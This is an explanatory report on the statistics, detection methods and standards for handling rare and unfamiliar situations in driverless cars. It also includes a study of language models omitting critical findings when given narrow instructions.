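| Kinds found in a billion miles | all 100, about 10 times each | about 1,000, nearly all once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | very many, if every fix works | 1.01 million |

Both tests produce about 1,000 surprises, so the totals alone can't show which world the car is in. In the second world, the car is almost as dangerous after the makers fix 1,000 problems as it was before.

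Engineers can tell the two apart with the Good–Turing estimate, provided they log every surprise before they fix anything. In the first world, almost no kind of surprise would appear just once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would be 99 percent. The earlier example, with 120 causes seen once, lies between them. If engineers fixed every cause they had seen, about 12 percent of the danger would remain, and surprises that used to come once every million miles would come about once every 8 million.

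Koopman believes that real driving is closer to the second world. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, which here means that very many kinds of event are each too rare to expect but are common taken together. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure that occurs.

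A heavy tail is to be expected partly because ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The car's training data will almost certainly include people, poles and stop signs, but may not include both arrangements.

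The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that a world with many independent features has exponentially many unusual cases, each different enough that fixing one doesn't fix the others. If that is right, Haug and colleagues' huge count of combinations overstates the number of failures, but they are right that new failures come from those combinations.

Much therefore depends on how far one fix helps with other problems. Koopman assumes in his arithmetic that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, but a learned model may also improve on similar cases. That improvement would have to be very large to eliminate most surprises. If each of the 1,000 fixes in the second world also removed 49 related kinds, half of the kinds would remain, and the car would still meet a surprise every 2 million miles. Some fixes may not work even for the case they target. Koopman cites the trouble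 with school buses and suspects that bad behaviour is harder to correct in systems where a single network turns sensor data into driving commands.

The numbers in the two worlds are illustrative, and the slide that applies the idea to the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Recent robotaxi failures are mixed evidence for a heavy tail. Tech Brew (2026) observes that many involve relatively common situations, such as school buses. Closed lanes and officers directing traffic are not unusual either. A company with failures like these still needs to improve at ordinary driving, whatever the shape of the tail.

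Koopman would still count the school buses as edge cases, because he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. He says that any car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has by definition met one. This definition helps engineers decide what to add to the training data, but it can't support the claim that most failures come from rare events, because under it a failure at every school bus in the country would count as an edge case. Testing that claim requires counting how often each situation occurs on the road, which companies could do with their own logs.

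### When the world changes

All of these estimates assume that the future resembles the past. Good–Turing assumes that the next event comes from the same mix of causes as the earlier ones. A company that has logged 1,000 takeovers in Phoenix can't use them to estimate how often snow in Boston will cause a new kind of takeover. The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, which requires both the roads and the car to stay the same.

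Carmakers keep updating their cars' software. Strictly speaking, each update creates a new system that has driven no miles. Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses only after the software release of August 2025, and no number of earlier miles could have shown that they would. But most updates change only part of the software, so earlier miles are still some evidence. How much weight to give them is a matter of judgment, which the formula leaves out.

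Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, consider it too expensive to repeat a full road test before every update, and they doubt that simulation can make up for the missing tests. In their example, a company uses 100 million miles of road data to build 10 billion miles of simulated driving. An event that happens once every 100 million miles has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from the road data, in which case the simulation may omit it too. If there were 100 such events, about 37 would be missing from the data, and one of those 37 would occur every 2.7 million miles on average.

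Koopman's two worlds are also fixed, whereas real roads acquire new vehicles, signs and customs, so even the second world is too hopeful in one respect. Suppose that a company has found and fixed every existing kind of surprise, but five new kinds appear each year, and each turns up once every 100 million miles. If the company's fleet drives 100 million miles a year, it takes about a year on average to meet each new kind. At any time, about five kinds have yet to be found, and the fleet meets one about every 20 million miles.

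A fleet ten times as large would find each new kind of contingency in about five weeks, so it would encounter an unfamiliar one only once every 200 million miles. But because it would drive ten times as far, it would still encounter about five unfamiliar ones a year.

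## Can a system tell that an input is unfamiliar?

If new kinds of surprise keep turning up however far a fleet drives, engineers can't prepare a response to each one. They can instead try to make the system detect when an input is unlike its model's training data, and then act cautiously. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. The software scores how familiar the input is and triggers a fallback, such as stopping, if the score falls below a threshold.

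The attraction is that nobody has to list the surprises in advance. The difficulty is finding a score that really measures familiarity.

### Scores from the classifier itself

The simplest score for how familiar an input is to a classifier is the probability it gives its top label. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that this probability is misleading on its own. When they fed random noise into a network that classifies handwritten digits, it gave its top label an average probability of 91 percent.

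The probability can still be used to rank inputs, because familiar ones usually get an even higher probability than unfamiliar ones. For a network trained on ten kinds of object, a familiar picture scored higher than a photograph of an unrelated scene about 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random scores. The method did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a program that had learned grammar from newspaper articles, words from newspapers scored higher than words from blogs only 61 percent of the time.

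One reason for the weakness is that softmax discards the overall level of a classifier's scores. Subtracting 2 from each of the plastic bag's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged, but it does change a quantity called the log-sum-exp:

log-sum-exp = ln(e^(first score) + e^(second score) + …)

| | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Rock | Probability of "rock" | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.86 | 4.15 |
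| After subtracting 2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.86 | 2.15 |

The logarithm of the top probability equals the top score minus the log-sum-exp. This is 4.0 − 4.15 in the first row and 2.0 − 2.15 in the second. Both equal −0.15, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two numbers.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the level itself. Its energy score is the negative of the log-sum-exp, so familiar inputs should have low energy. With a threshold of 3 on the log-sum-exp, the software would accept the first row as familiar and flag the second.

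One network trained on ten kinds of object assigned a probability of 1.0 to its label for a familiar picture and 0.99 to its label for a photograph of a house number, which matched none of the ten. The log-sum-exp of the network's raw outputs separated the two much better, at 11.19 for the familiar picture and 7.11 for the house number.

Each method's threshold was set so that 95 percent of familiar images passed. Averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, 51 percent also passed with the softmax score and 33 percent with the energy score. The energy score is a clear improvement, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that it is easy to compute and has no settings to tune. But it still missed a third of the unfamiliar images and flagged 5 percent of the familiar ones.

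Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the score of the right label. But the usual training penalty depends only on the differences between scores, so it would not change if every score for an image rose or fell by the same amount. The penalty therefore does not guarantee that familiar images get higher scores, though they tend to in practice, perhaps because they contain more of the patterns the network has learned.

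Training the network to give low energy to familiar images and high energy to a large assortment of other pictures reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar to about 3 percent. It matters how well this training works on objects unlike any in the assortment, because an unforeseen contingency may involve such an object.

### Distance from the training examples

Another approach ignores the labels and measures how far an input lies from the training data. The distance is between the features that a network computes before it scores the labels. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes two common versions. One finds the stored training examples closest to the input and uses the distance to, say, the tenth nearest. The other, the Mahalanobis distance, compares the input with the average of the training examples and allows for how much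 they vary. For a single feature, it is:

distance = difference from the average ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a feature averages 5 in pictures of rocks, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A bag with a value of 7 is four standard deviations away, which is very unusual for a rock. If rocks varied more, with a standard deviation of 2, the same bag would be only one standard deviation away. With several features, the calculation also accounts for features that tend to rise and fall together.

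How well an input's distance from the training data indicates unfamiliarity depends on the features used to measure it. The classifier that identified wolves by their snowy backgrounds would probably place a husky in snow very close to its training pictures of wolves. The snow that led it to mislabel the husky would also make the picture seem familiar.

### Eight methods on simulated roads

Researchers first developed most of these methods to sort photographs or find scratches on factory parts. Anomalies are harder to detect in road images, because almost everything in the picture is normal and the anomaly may be a few pixels of debris.

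Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, tested eight anomaly detectors on AnoVox, a dataset made with a driving simulator. They used 1,850 camera frames from ten road scenes, and about 14.8 percent contained an object that didn't belong there. They trained the detectors only on normal frames, then tested whether they could identify which frames contained an anomaly and which pixels belonged to it.

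The table gives some of the best results. The F1 score combines the share of flagged frames that contain an anomaly with the share of anomalous frames that the detector flags. Average precision measures how well the detector ranks anomalous pixels above normal ones, averaged over all thresholds. A perfect detector would score 1 on both.

| Method | What it measures | F1 for frames | Average precision for pixels | Time per frame |
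|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Distance to the nearest stored patches | 0.97 | 0.09 | 333 ms |
| FastFlow | Probability under a learned model of normal features | 0.97 | 0.39 | 28 ms |
| CFA | Distance to adapted clusters of normal patches | 0.86 | 0.68 | 195 ms |
| Tiny-Dinomaly | Error in reconstructing features | 0.93 | 0.66 | 19 ms |

PatchCore was among the best methods at detecting that something was wrong but among the worst at locating it. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its memory, which stores patches of normal scenes without recording where in the picture they came from. Location matters in driving because an odd object on a roof beside the road calls for a different response from one in the car's lane.

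Tiny-Dinomaly may be the most practical of the four, because it is fast enough for a camera that delivers 20 to 30 frames a second and needs less than 40 megabytes of memory. The larger version of the method still tended to miss small or distant objects, and it made mistakes on curved roads. A fast car needs to detect distant objects while they still look small, since by the time they look large there may be no room to stop.

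The frame scores are also somewhat inflated. Genilotti and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its best F1 score on the test frames themselves, but a carmaker has to choose one beforehand. Anomalies were also far more common in the test frames than on real roads, so if a detector had the same error rates in ordinary driving, a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

### Lidar and real objects on real roads

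The Spotting the Unexpected benchmark uses real lidar recordings of drives past buckets, chairs, surfboards and other objects, some of which the researchers had placed on the road. The individual lidar points are labelled. In one evaluation, the 1,960 scans contained nearly 194 million points, of which about 0.045 percent were anomalous, so ranking the points at random would give an average precision of about 0.045 percent.

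*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 61.31 percent on the hidden test set, compared with 5.17 percent for the best earlier method in its comparison. In the paper's example, an ordinary lidar model labelled an armchair in the road as road surface. This is more dangerous than labelling a bag as a rock, because a car would not slow down for road surface.

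Much of the improvement came from artificial anomalies. The researchers took patches of road from ordinary scans, raised them into irregular bumps, and trained the network to flag them. They also adjusted the scores because some classes, such as road and buildings, have far more points than others. On the validation set, which researchers can use while developing a method, the full system scored 74.24 percent. When they trained instead on unlabelled objects in the original data, such as bins and parking meters, the score was only 2.09 percent. Those objects were too similar to each other, so a network could memorise them without learning anything general about unfamiliar objects.

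Finding points is easier than finding whole objects. When the researchers grouped the flagged points, the groups matched only about 26 percent of the anomalous objects in the test set. Some of the unmatched objects may have had a few flagged points, which could be enough to make a car drive more cautiously but would not give a planner the object's outline.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, added images from eight cameras to a lidar detector, which raised average precision on the validation set from 30.02 to 35.67 percent. The combined system did better than an earlier lidar-only method even with every camera blacked out. The paper's comparison table is misleading about which method leads, because it omits Li and colleagues' much higher score on the same set. The gain in precision is still useful evidence that cameras add information that lidar lacks.

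### Looking for holes in the road

Some methods need no extra training. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) uses an ordinary network to divide a camera image into regions such as road, car and person. The software then traces the outline of the road region and fills it in. Any part of the filled shape that the network didn't label as road probably contains an object.

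The gap may just be a car, so the software cuts out that piece of the picture and passes it to CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP compares the piece with descriptions of 19 familiar classes. If one matches with more than 80 percent confidence, the software treats the object as ordinary. Otherwise, it marks an anomaly. In one version, CLIP also compares the piece with phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road".

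The next table gives average precision, in percent, on three sets of real photographs.

| Method | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 6.0 | 20.6 | 43.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | not given | not given | 25.9 |
| Energy, with retraining on pasted-in objects | 58.8 | 45.1 | 10.5 |
| Gaps in the road, checked by CLIP | 67.4 | 75.3 | 93.2 |
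| The same, with phrases for unexpected objects | 75.0 | 75.6 | 93.2 |

The energy method easily beat softmax on the first two sets but did much worse on the third, so a good result on one collection of strange objects is weak evidence of how a method will do on another. The sets are also small, with 100, 60 and 30 images, and some of the advantage in the last two rows may come from a newer underlying network.

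Designers do know what a clear road looks like, and looking for gaps makes good use of that knowledge. But the method works only if the network leaves a gap. If the network labelled an armchair as road, as the lidar model did, the road shape would have no hole and CLIP would never receive the picture.

### From a false-positive rate to false stops

Researchers often report a "false-positive rate at 95 percent", which has two opposite meanings. For Liu and colleagues, it is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when 95 percent of familiar images pass, so it measures misses. In the road benchmarks, it is the share of normal points or pixels that the detector flags when it finds 95 percent of the anomalous ones, so it measures false alarms.

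The rate for Zhang and colleagues' combined system was 10.61 percent, or 20.55 million normal points wrongly flagged over 1,960 scans. That is about 10,500 per scan, compared with an average of about 42 correctly flagged points, so a car could not drive if it stopped for every flagged point.

A real system would group neighbouring points and discard small clusters. Suppose that this works well enough to leave a false obstacle in only one ordinary scan in 1,000, and that the car processes 20 scans a second. Then:

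20 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 72 scans with a false obstacle per hour

A false obstacle would probably persist for several scans, because successive scans are so similar. If each false obstacle lasted ten scans, the car would make about seven false stops an hour.

The worked example in ISO 21448 allowed an emergency-braking system one needless stop per million miles. At an average of 30 mph, a million miles takes about 33,000 hours, and the car would process 2.4 billion scans in that time. Engineers can get closer to the allowed rate of needless stops by making the system wait for an obstacle to persist, or slow down gently instead of stopping. But waiting uses up braking distance, as it did in Tempe.

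### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Even with a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, a car would still need a way to decide what to do. A parade float, a fallen advertising banner and a sofa in the fast lane may all be equally unlike the training data, but only some of them are worth braking for. Uber's crash in Tempe showed that labelling an object "unknown" doesn't settle how to respond to it.

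The opposite mistake, failing to flag a danger because it looks familiar, is more worrying. A child running into the road is dangerous, but a well-trained network will have processed many examples of children. School buses are familiar too, and measuring how familiar a bus looks could not have revealed the conflict between Waymo's two rules about them.

Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers as separate problems. Their digit reader misread 1.7 percent of its test images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86 percent. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged any of the errors.

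Unfamiliar combinations, such as Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign, are another problem. A detector that scores each patch of the image separately may score the person, the pole and the sign as normal. Telling the worker from a pedestrian requires some understanding of what people do with signs.

### Models that can name almost anything

Vision-language models seem well suited to this problem. They are trained on images and text covering far more than roads, so they can name an armchair or a surfboard even if no driving dataset has a label for one. They also encode some general knowledge of what such objects are for.

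An ordinary object detector draws a box around each object it recognises. During training, it learns to treat everything without a label as background, so it may not draw a box around an unfamiliar object. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes* that a score for unfamiliarity is useless in that case, because there is no box to score.

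An open-vocabulary detector can search for anything described in words. But nobody knows the name of an unforeseen object in advance, so the description has to be vague, such as "obstacle". Ilyas and colleagues compared this approach with detectors they had trained specifically to find strange objects.

To make the training pictures, the researchers asked ChatGPT for things that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to add them to real street scenes. An open-vocabulary detector then checked that each object had appeared and drew a tight box around it. The researchers trained several detectors on these pictures, with one extra class for everything unfamiliar.

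The table shows average precision, in percent, on three sets of real photographs. In this test, a detector has to recognise that an object is unfamiliar and place a box correctly around it.

| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-vocabulary, no special training | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Image-only, trained on painted-in objects | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| Best trained detector on each set | 57.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

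The detector in the second row is fairly small and takes no text, yet it did at least as well as the open-vocabulary detector on every set. Training to find unusual objects apparently helped more than being able to name them. Language models still helped indirectly, by suggesting the objects and checking the pictures.

The number of individual objects a detector found depended heavily on its training. The RoadObstacle photographs contained 557 obstacles. A detector trained only on ordinary classes put boxes around 142 of them, and one with an added score for unfamiliar boxes found 16. The detector trained on painted-in objects found 474, but it also drew 471 false boxes. On RoadAnomaly, which includes crowded scenes such as flocks of sheep, it found 419 of 731 objects and drew 1,222 false boxes.

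Adding the extra class lowered average precision on ordinary objects by about two percentage points. The largest drop was for bicycles, from 35.8 to 32.3 percent. A carmaker would have to weigh better detection of sofas against slightly worse detection of cyclists, who are much more common.

The name of the extra class also affected the results. When Ilyas and colleagues trained an open-vocabulary detector with that class named "anomaly" instead of "OOD" (out-of-distribution), its score rose from 21.4 to 26.9 percent on the RoadAnomaly dataset but fell from 27.4 to 25.7 percent on Lost and Found. A designer who tested on only one of these datasets could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which word to use.

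### When the instruction is too narrow

A general model may recognise a hazard and still leave it out of its answer. Shin (2026) tested this in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* with an experiment modelled on a well-known psychology study, in which people counting basketball passes often fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

In June 2026, Shin gave four models 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. The models mentioned the second finding in nearly every case when asked to report everything clinically significant, but often left it out when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

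| Model | Mentioned the second finding during the nodule work-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

A stricter instruction, to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, reduced all four to zero. That result is less interesting because the models did what they were told. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were also following instructions. This is a fair point about the danger, but people who miss the gorilla are usually surprised to learn that it was there, whereas a model that obeys an order to keep quiet hasn't necessarily missed anything. The work-up is the better test, since a doctor who asks about a nodule would want to know about a collapsing lung.

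The length of the answer seemed to matter. In a follow-up with 24 of the cases, models asked a single narrow question gave very short answers and almost never mentioned the second finding. When asked three questions, they gave longer answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88 percent of cases, but the two OpenAI models still never did.

Shin also tested the same four models on images, placing a yellow star or a faint disc over the lungs in chest pictures and asking the models to count the ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When Shin asked for a description of everything in the picture, the models mentioned it between 79 and 96 percent of the time. A later check found that two of the twelve original pictures were duplicates and two weren't X-rays at all, but removing them made little difference.

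The effect was weaker for driving. In 36 written traffic scenes, Shin asked the models to report the status of the vehicle ahead while something else, such as a child entering the road, posed a danger. The models mentioned the danger in 58 to 97 percent of cases, and in nearly all cases when asked for every hazard. Shin suggests that these hazards were more striking than the medical ones. Even 97 percent would be too low for a car if the missed hazards included children. Because the scenes were text, the experiment tested whether the models would report a danger described to them, not whether they could find a child in a camera image.

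If a car used such a model for perception and the model omitted a child, the child would be missing from the planner's list of objects. That would be a perception failure, even though an overly narrow instruction caused it.

Shin gave 24 of the radiology cases to three more powerful models, and only one usually mentioned the second finding during the work-up. GPT-5 never did, though only nine of its answers were usable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely or never did. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent of cases across the two narrow instructions. It still did so in 96 percent when Shin told it that mentioning anything else would count as a failure. The difference therefore seems to depend on how a company trains its models, not just on how capable they are.

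A second model could also catch what the first left out. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original case descriptions and GPT-4o mini's nodule reports, none of which mentioned the second finding, and asked it to flag anything critical that was missing. It flagged the omission in all 24 cases. Sonnet had left out about half of these findings when asked to work up the nodule, so the broader instruction probably mattered more than the choice of model.

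The check raised false alerts in three of 24 cases that had no second finding. None reported an emergency that didn't exist. One was an objection to the recommended follow-up for the nodule, and the other two were about missing details. But if only one case in 100 had a dangerous second finding, false alerts at that rate would outnumber real ones by about 12 to one. By the rule of three, 24 successes in a row rule out only miss rates above about 12 percent.

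The other results need similar caution. Shin built the cases from templates, so they are tidier than real patients' records, and a small trial with real X-rays gave no reliable numbers. Shin used two language models to judge the answers. Their judgments agreed closely, but they were given only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the nodule work-up three weeks later and gave them whole answers, the rates for the two OpenAI models rose from under 10 percent to about 20. Some findings counted as omitted may therefore have appeared late in a long answer. All seven models also had newer versions by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.8's results suggest that training may fix the problem.

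A second look is harder to arrange in a car, which covers 20 metres every second at 45 mph, than in a hospital, which can wait a minute for another model to read a report. A slower model could still supply hints to the faster software, as Waymo's does, but it would need a broad instruction, and the car would need enough warning to use a slow answer.

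## Finding contingencies before and after deployment

A detector of unfamiliar inputs will miss some of them, and it can't determine how the system should respond to the ones it catches. Designers therefore also have to look for unplanned situations by analyzing and testing the system before release and monitoring it in use. For cars, the main guide is ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when no part is broken.

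### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO published a provisional version in 2019, mainly for driver-assistance features, and the first full edition in June 2022. The full edition also covers driverless cars, as well as remote assistance that could create a hazard, such as the help Waymo's cars requested at dark traffic lights. The 2022 text is still current, though work on a second edition began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards institute.

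The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developers know about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: keep these scenarios safe as the design changes | Area 4: no work needed |
| Hazardous | Area 2: assess the risk, then improve the system or restrict its use | Area 3: search for these scenarios and estimate the remaining risk |

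Suppose a car brakes for manhole covers because their radar echoes resemble an obstacle's. The scenario starts in area 3, moves to area 2 when testers discover it, and moves to area 1 if engineers fix it. Nobody can list what remains in area 3, so engineers have to estimate its risk statistically.

The 2019 edition required developers to shrink area 3 as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort", which let each company decide when to stop looking. The 2022 edition is stricter. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, developers must show with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk meets a criterion and, before release, define a process for monitoring cars in use.

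"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, so what Haug and colleagues call an "overlooked known" stays in area 3 until somebody asks the right expert. Asking costs much less than driving a million miles to find it.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that some of the SOTIF standard's key definitions are circular. The standard defines hazardous behaviour in terms of triggering conditions and design shortcomings, and defines both of those in terms of hazardous behaviour. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether a brief, needless tap on the brakes counts as hazardous.

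The emergency braking example in the 2019 edition avoids this problem by setting a threshold. ISO counts braking as hazardous if it lasts more than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it. Deceleration in the example builds up at 15 metres per second cubed, so the car slows by about 0.9 metres per second (2 mph) in that time.

To decide how often needless braking is tolerable, the example starts with ordinary traffic:

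distance between rear-end collisions = number of cars × yearly distance per car ÷ rear-end collisions per year

In the United States, police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, according to NHTSA, and people drove about 3.3 trillion miles, or about 1.5 million miles per crash. If a simulation shows that one in ten needless brakings causes a collision, the system can brake needlessly once every 150,000 miles without exceeding the existing rate. This limit holds only if the public will tolerate crashes caused by a machine as readily as crashes caused by people.

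### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires companies that follow it to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said they were "standardizing the safety case", not the product.

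The third and current edition of UL 4600 added trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement (2023) announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*. An annex with an example safety case was on the agenda for a committee meeting in April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US consumer-safety regulator, CPSC.

UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up all of a vehicle's risks. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that carmakers tend instead to judge each hazard separately and call the car safe if none is unreasonable. If a car had 1,000 hazards that each killed someone once every 10 billion miles, each would seem negligible, but together they would cause a death every 10 million miles, about nine times the rate for human drivers.

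The standard also lists many unusual conditions for developers to consider. But it gives the company considerable freedom to define "safe," so a reader has to check the definition as well as the evidence.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components in cars, mainly those that use machine learning. ISO 21448 leads engineers to ask whether a car brakes for plastic bags, and ISO/PAS 8800 leads them to ask why, for example by checking whether the training data included any bags. ISO/PAS 8800 is a provisional specification, still in its first edition. In October 2026, ISO registered projects for the first two parts of a series of full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and Part 2 covers general requirements.

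### A plastic bag at 65 mph

The emergency braking in ISO's 2019 example works only up to 80 km/h (50 mph), so it doesn't cover a bag on a freeway. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second), with another car 29 metres behind it, when its camera detects a pale object in its lane 100 metres ahead.

The object could be an empty bag, a bag with something heavy in it or a pale rock. The software might classify it as light debris, a solid object, an animal or something unidentified, or it might not report it at all. The most dangerous mistake is to classify a rock as light debris or fail to report it, since the car would then hit it at full speed. Classifying an empty bag as a solid object is dangerous mainly because the car might brake suddenly and be hit from behind.

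If the front car brakes at 7 m/s² and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard, the difference in their speeds is:

closing speed = deceleration × reaction time = 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 metres per second

The gap closes after about 3.5 seconds, and the rear car hits the front one at a relative speed of about 23 mph.

Hard braking risks a rear-end collision whether or not the object is solid, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the object is solid, multiplied by the harm of hitting it, exceeds the harm of braking. If hitting a solid object is ten times as harmful as braking hard with a car close behind, the probability must exceed 10 percent. With nobody behind, hitting the object might be 1,000 times as harmful as braking, and the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. The software should therefore check for a following car before deciding how to respond to the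 bag.

The car can also slow gently while it collects more evidence. Stopping from 65 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 60 metres, so at full speed the car can wait 1.4 seconds before it has to brake hard. If it slows at 2 m/s² instead, it can wait two seconds. By then it is travelling at 56 mph and is 46 metres from the object. It needs 45 metres to stop, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. Its brake lights will also have warned the driver behind.

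Each rule for the car's response rests on an assumption that engineers can test and then monitor.

| Rule | Assumption | Test that could expose a mistake | Signal to monitor in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive over light debris | Nothing that looks like plastic film has a heavy object inside | Bags on a closed track, some empty and some stuffed with foam to represent a heavy load | Jolts from the suspension just after the car drives over "light debris" |
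| Slow gently for an unidentified object | The car detects the object 100 metres away and can identify it within two seconds | Objects that appear late from behind a truck, at dusk and in rain | Distance at which the car first detects an object and at which its label stops changing |
| Brake hard if the object is probably solid | The probability is accurate | Empty bags in low sun and gusts of wind, with a soft dummy car following | Hard braking for objects that later images show to be harmless |
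| Treat a drifting object as light | Only light objects drift | A dummy deer that moves in short bursts, and a loose wheel | Objects that the car labelled "drifting" and later relabelled |

*Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, recommends that developers record their assumptions in a standard form so that later teams and users can question them. Test plans can also have gaps. ISO's 2019 example divides test driving by time of day, speed and weather, with 5 percent in fog and 5 percent in snow, but has no category for wind. A company could therefore complete the plan on calm days without ever encountering a flying bag.

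After these tests, some risk will remain because no sensor on the car can weigh a bag. In ISO's example, the developers accept a similar risk. The emergency brakes still react to a moving drinks can, but the developers assume that such cans are rare enough to ignore. It would be better to estimate how often these cases occur. Suppose a car meets a bag in its lane once every 1,000 miles and one bag in 100,000 has something dangerous inside. That is one dangerous bag every 100 million miles, close to the rate of deaths from all crashes on American roads. Most of these bags would not kill anyone, but calling them "very rare" is not enough to justify ignoring them.

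### Requirements without a definition of "pedestrian"

A designer can specify how quickly brakes must respond, but not exactly what a pedestrian looks like. A definition based on a walking person would exclude wheelchair users, and one based on a human outline might exclude somebody carrying a mattress. In one of ISO's 2019 examples, software labels a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian but discards the detection because the speed is implausible for a pedestrian.

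Designers often specify a success rate, such as detecting 99.9 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres, with separate targets for children and for night driving. They need a set of labelled test pictures to measure it, so the choice of pictures and the labelling instructions become part of the specification. If the pictures include no wheelchair users, a system can meet the target even if it cannot detect them.

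In 2022, Boyue Caroline Hu, Rick Salay and colleagues proposed a requirement that uses human perception as the standard. If a change to an image doesn't affect what people recognise in it, it shouldn't affect the software's answer. To apply this, engineers add fog or blur to pictures in small steps and ask people what the pictures show. They then require the software to remain reliable up to the point where people's accuracy starts to fall.

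Suppose that people recognise pedestrians as well as before until fog has removed 70 percent of a picture's contrast. If the software is required to tolerate as much fog as people do, it fails the requirement if it starts to make mistakes at 40 percent, even though nobody has defined "pedestrian". Hu and colleagues collected answers from about 2,000 people for eight kinds of image change and used them to test 13 image classifiers. One version of the requirement compares the software's accuracy before and after the change. Another checks only whether its answer stays the same, so it doesn't need labelled pictures.

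This is a good minimum, but it shouldn't be the upper limit. Lidar can detect somebody in dark clothes at night whom no person could recognise in a photograph, and a car with lidar should have to detect them. The method also covers only changes that somebody has thought to apply. For example, adding fog to pictures of people walking doesn't test whether the system can recognise a person on a skateboard.

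### Generating rare scenes

Simulation lets engineers test dangerous scenes without endangering anyone, but deciding which scenes to create is difficult. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 driving behaviours and combines them with different operating conditions to produce families of scenarios, each with pass/fail criteria. It also proposes sorting a fleet's driving records by the same list to show which behaviours the cars have rarely performed.

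*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to turn written descriptions, such as a narrow passage or a hidden object, into simulator layouts. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit in a layout, the system flags it as an area 3 scenario. The agents can also build layouts around rules in their instructions, such as "don't go near tables".

Simulated tests have found weaknesses that average scores can hide. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested how sensor noise affects models that turn images and text into driving actions. Two kinds of disturbance could cause the same average error in the planned path, yet one could be riskier because it caused severe errors more often.

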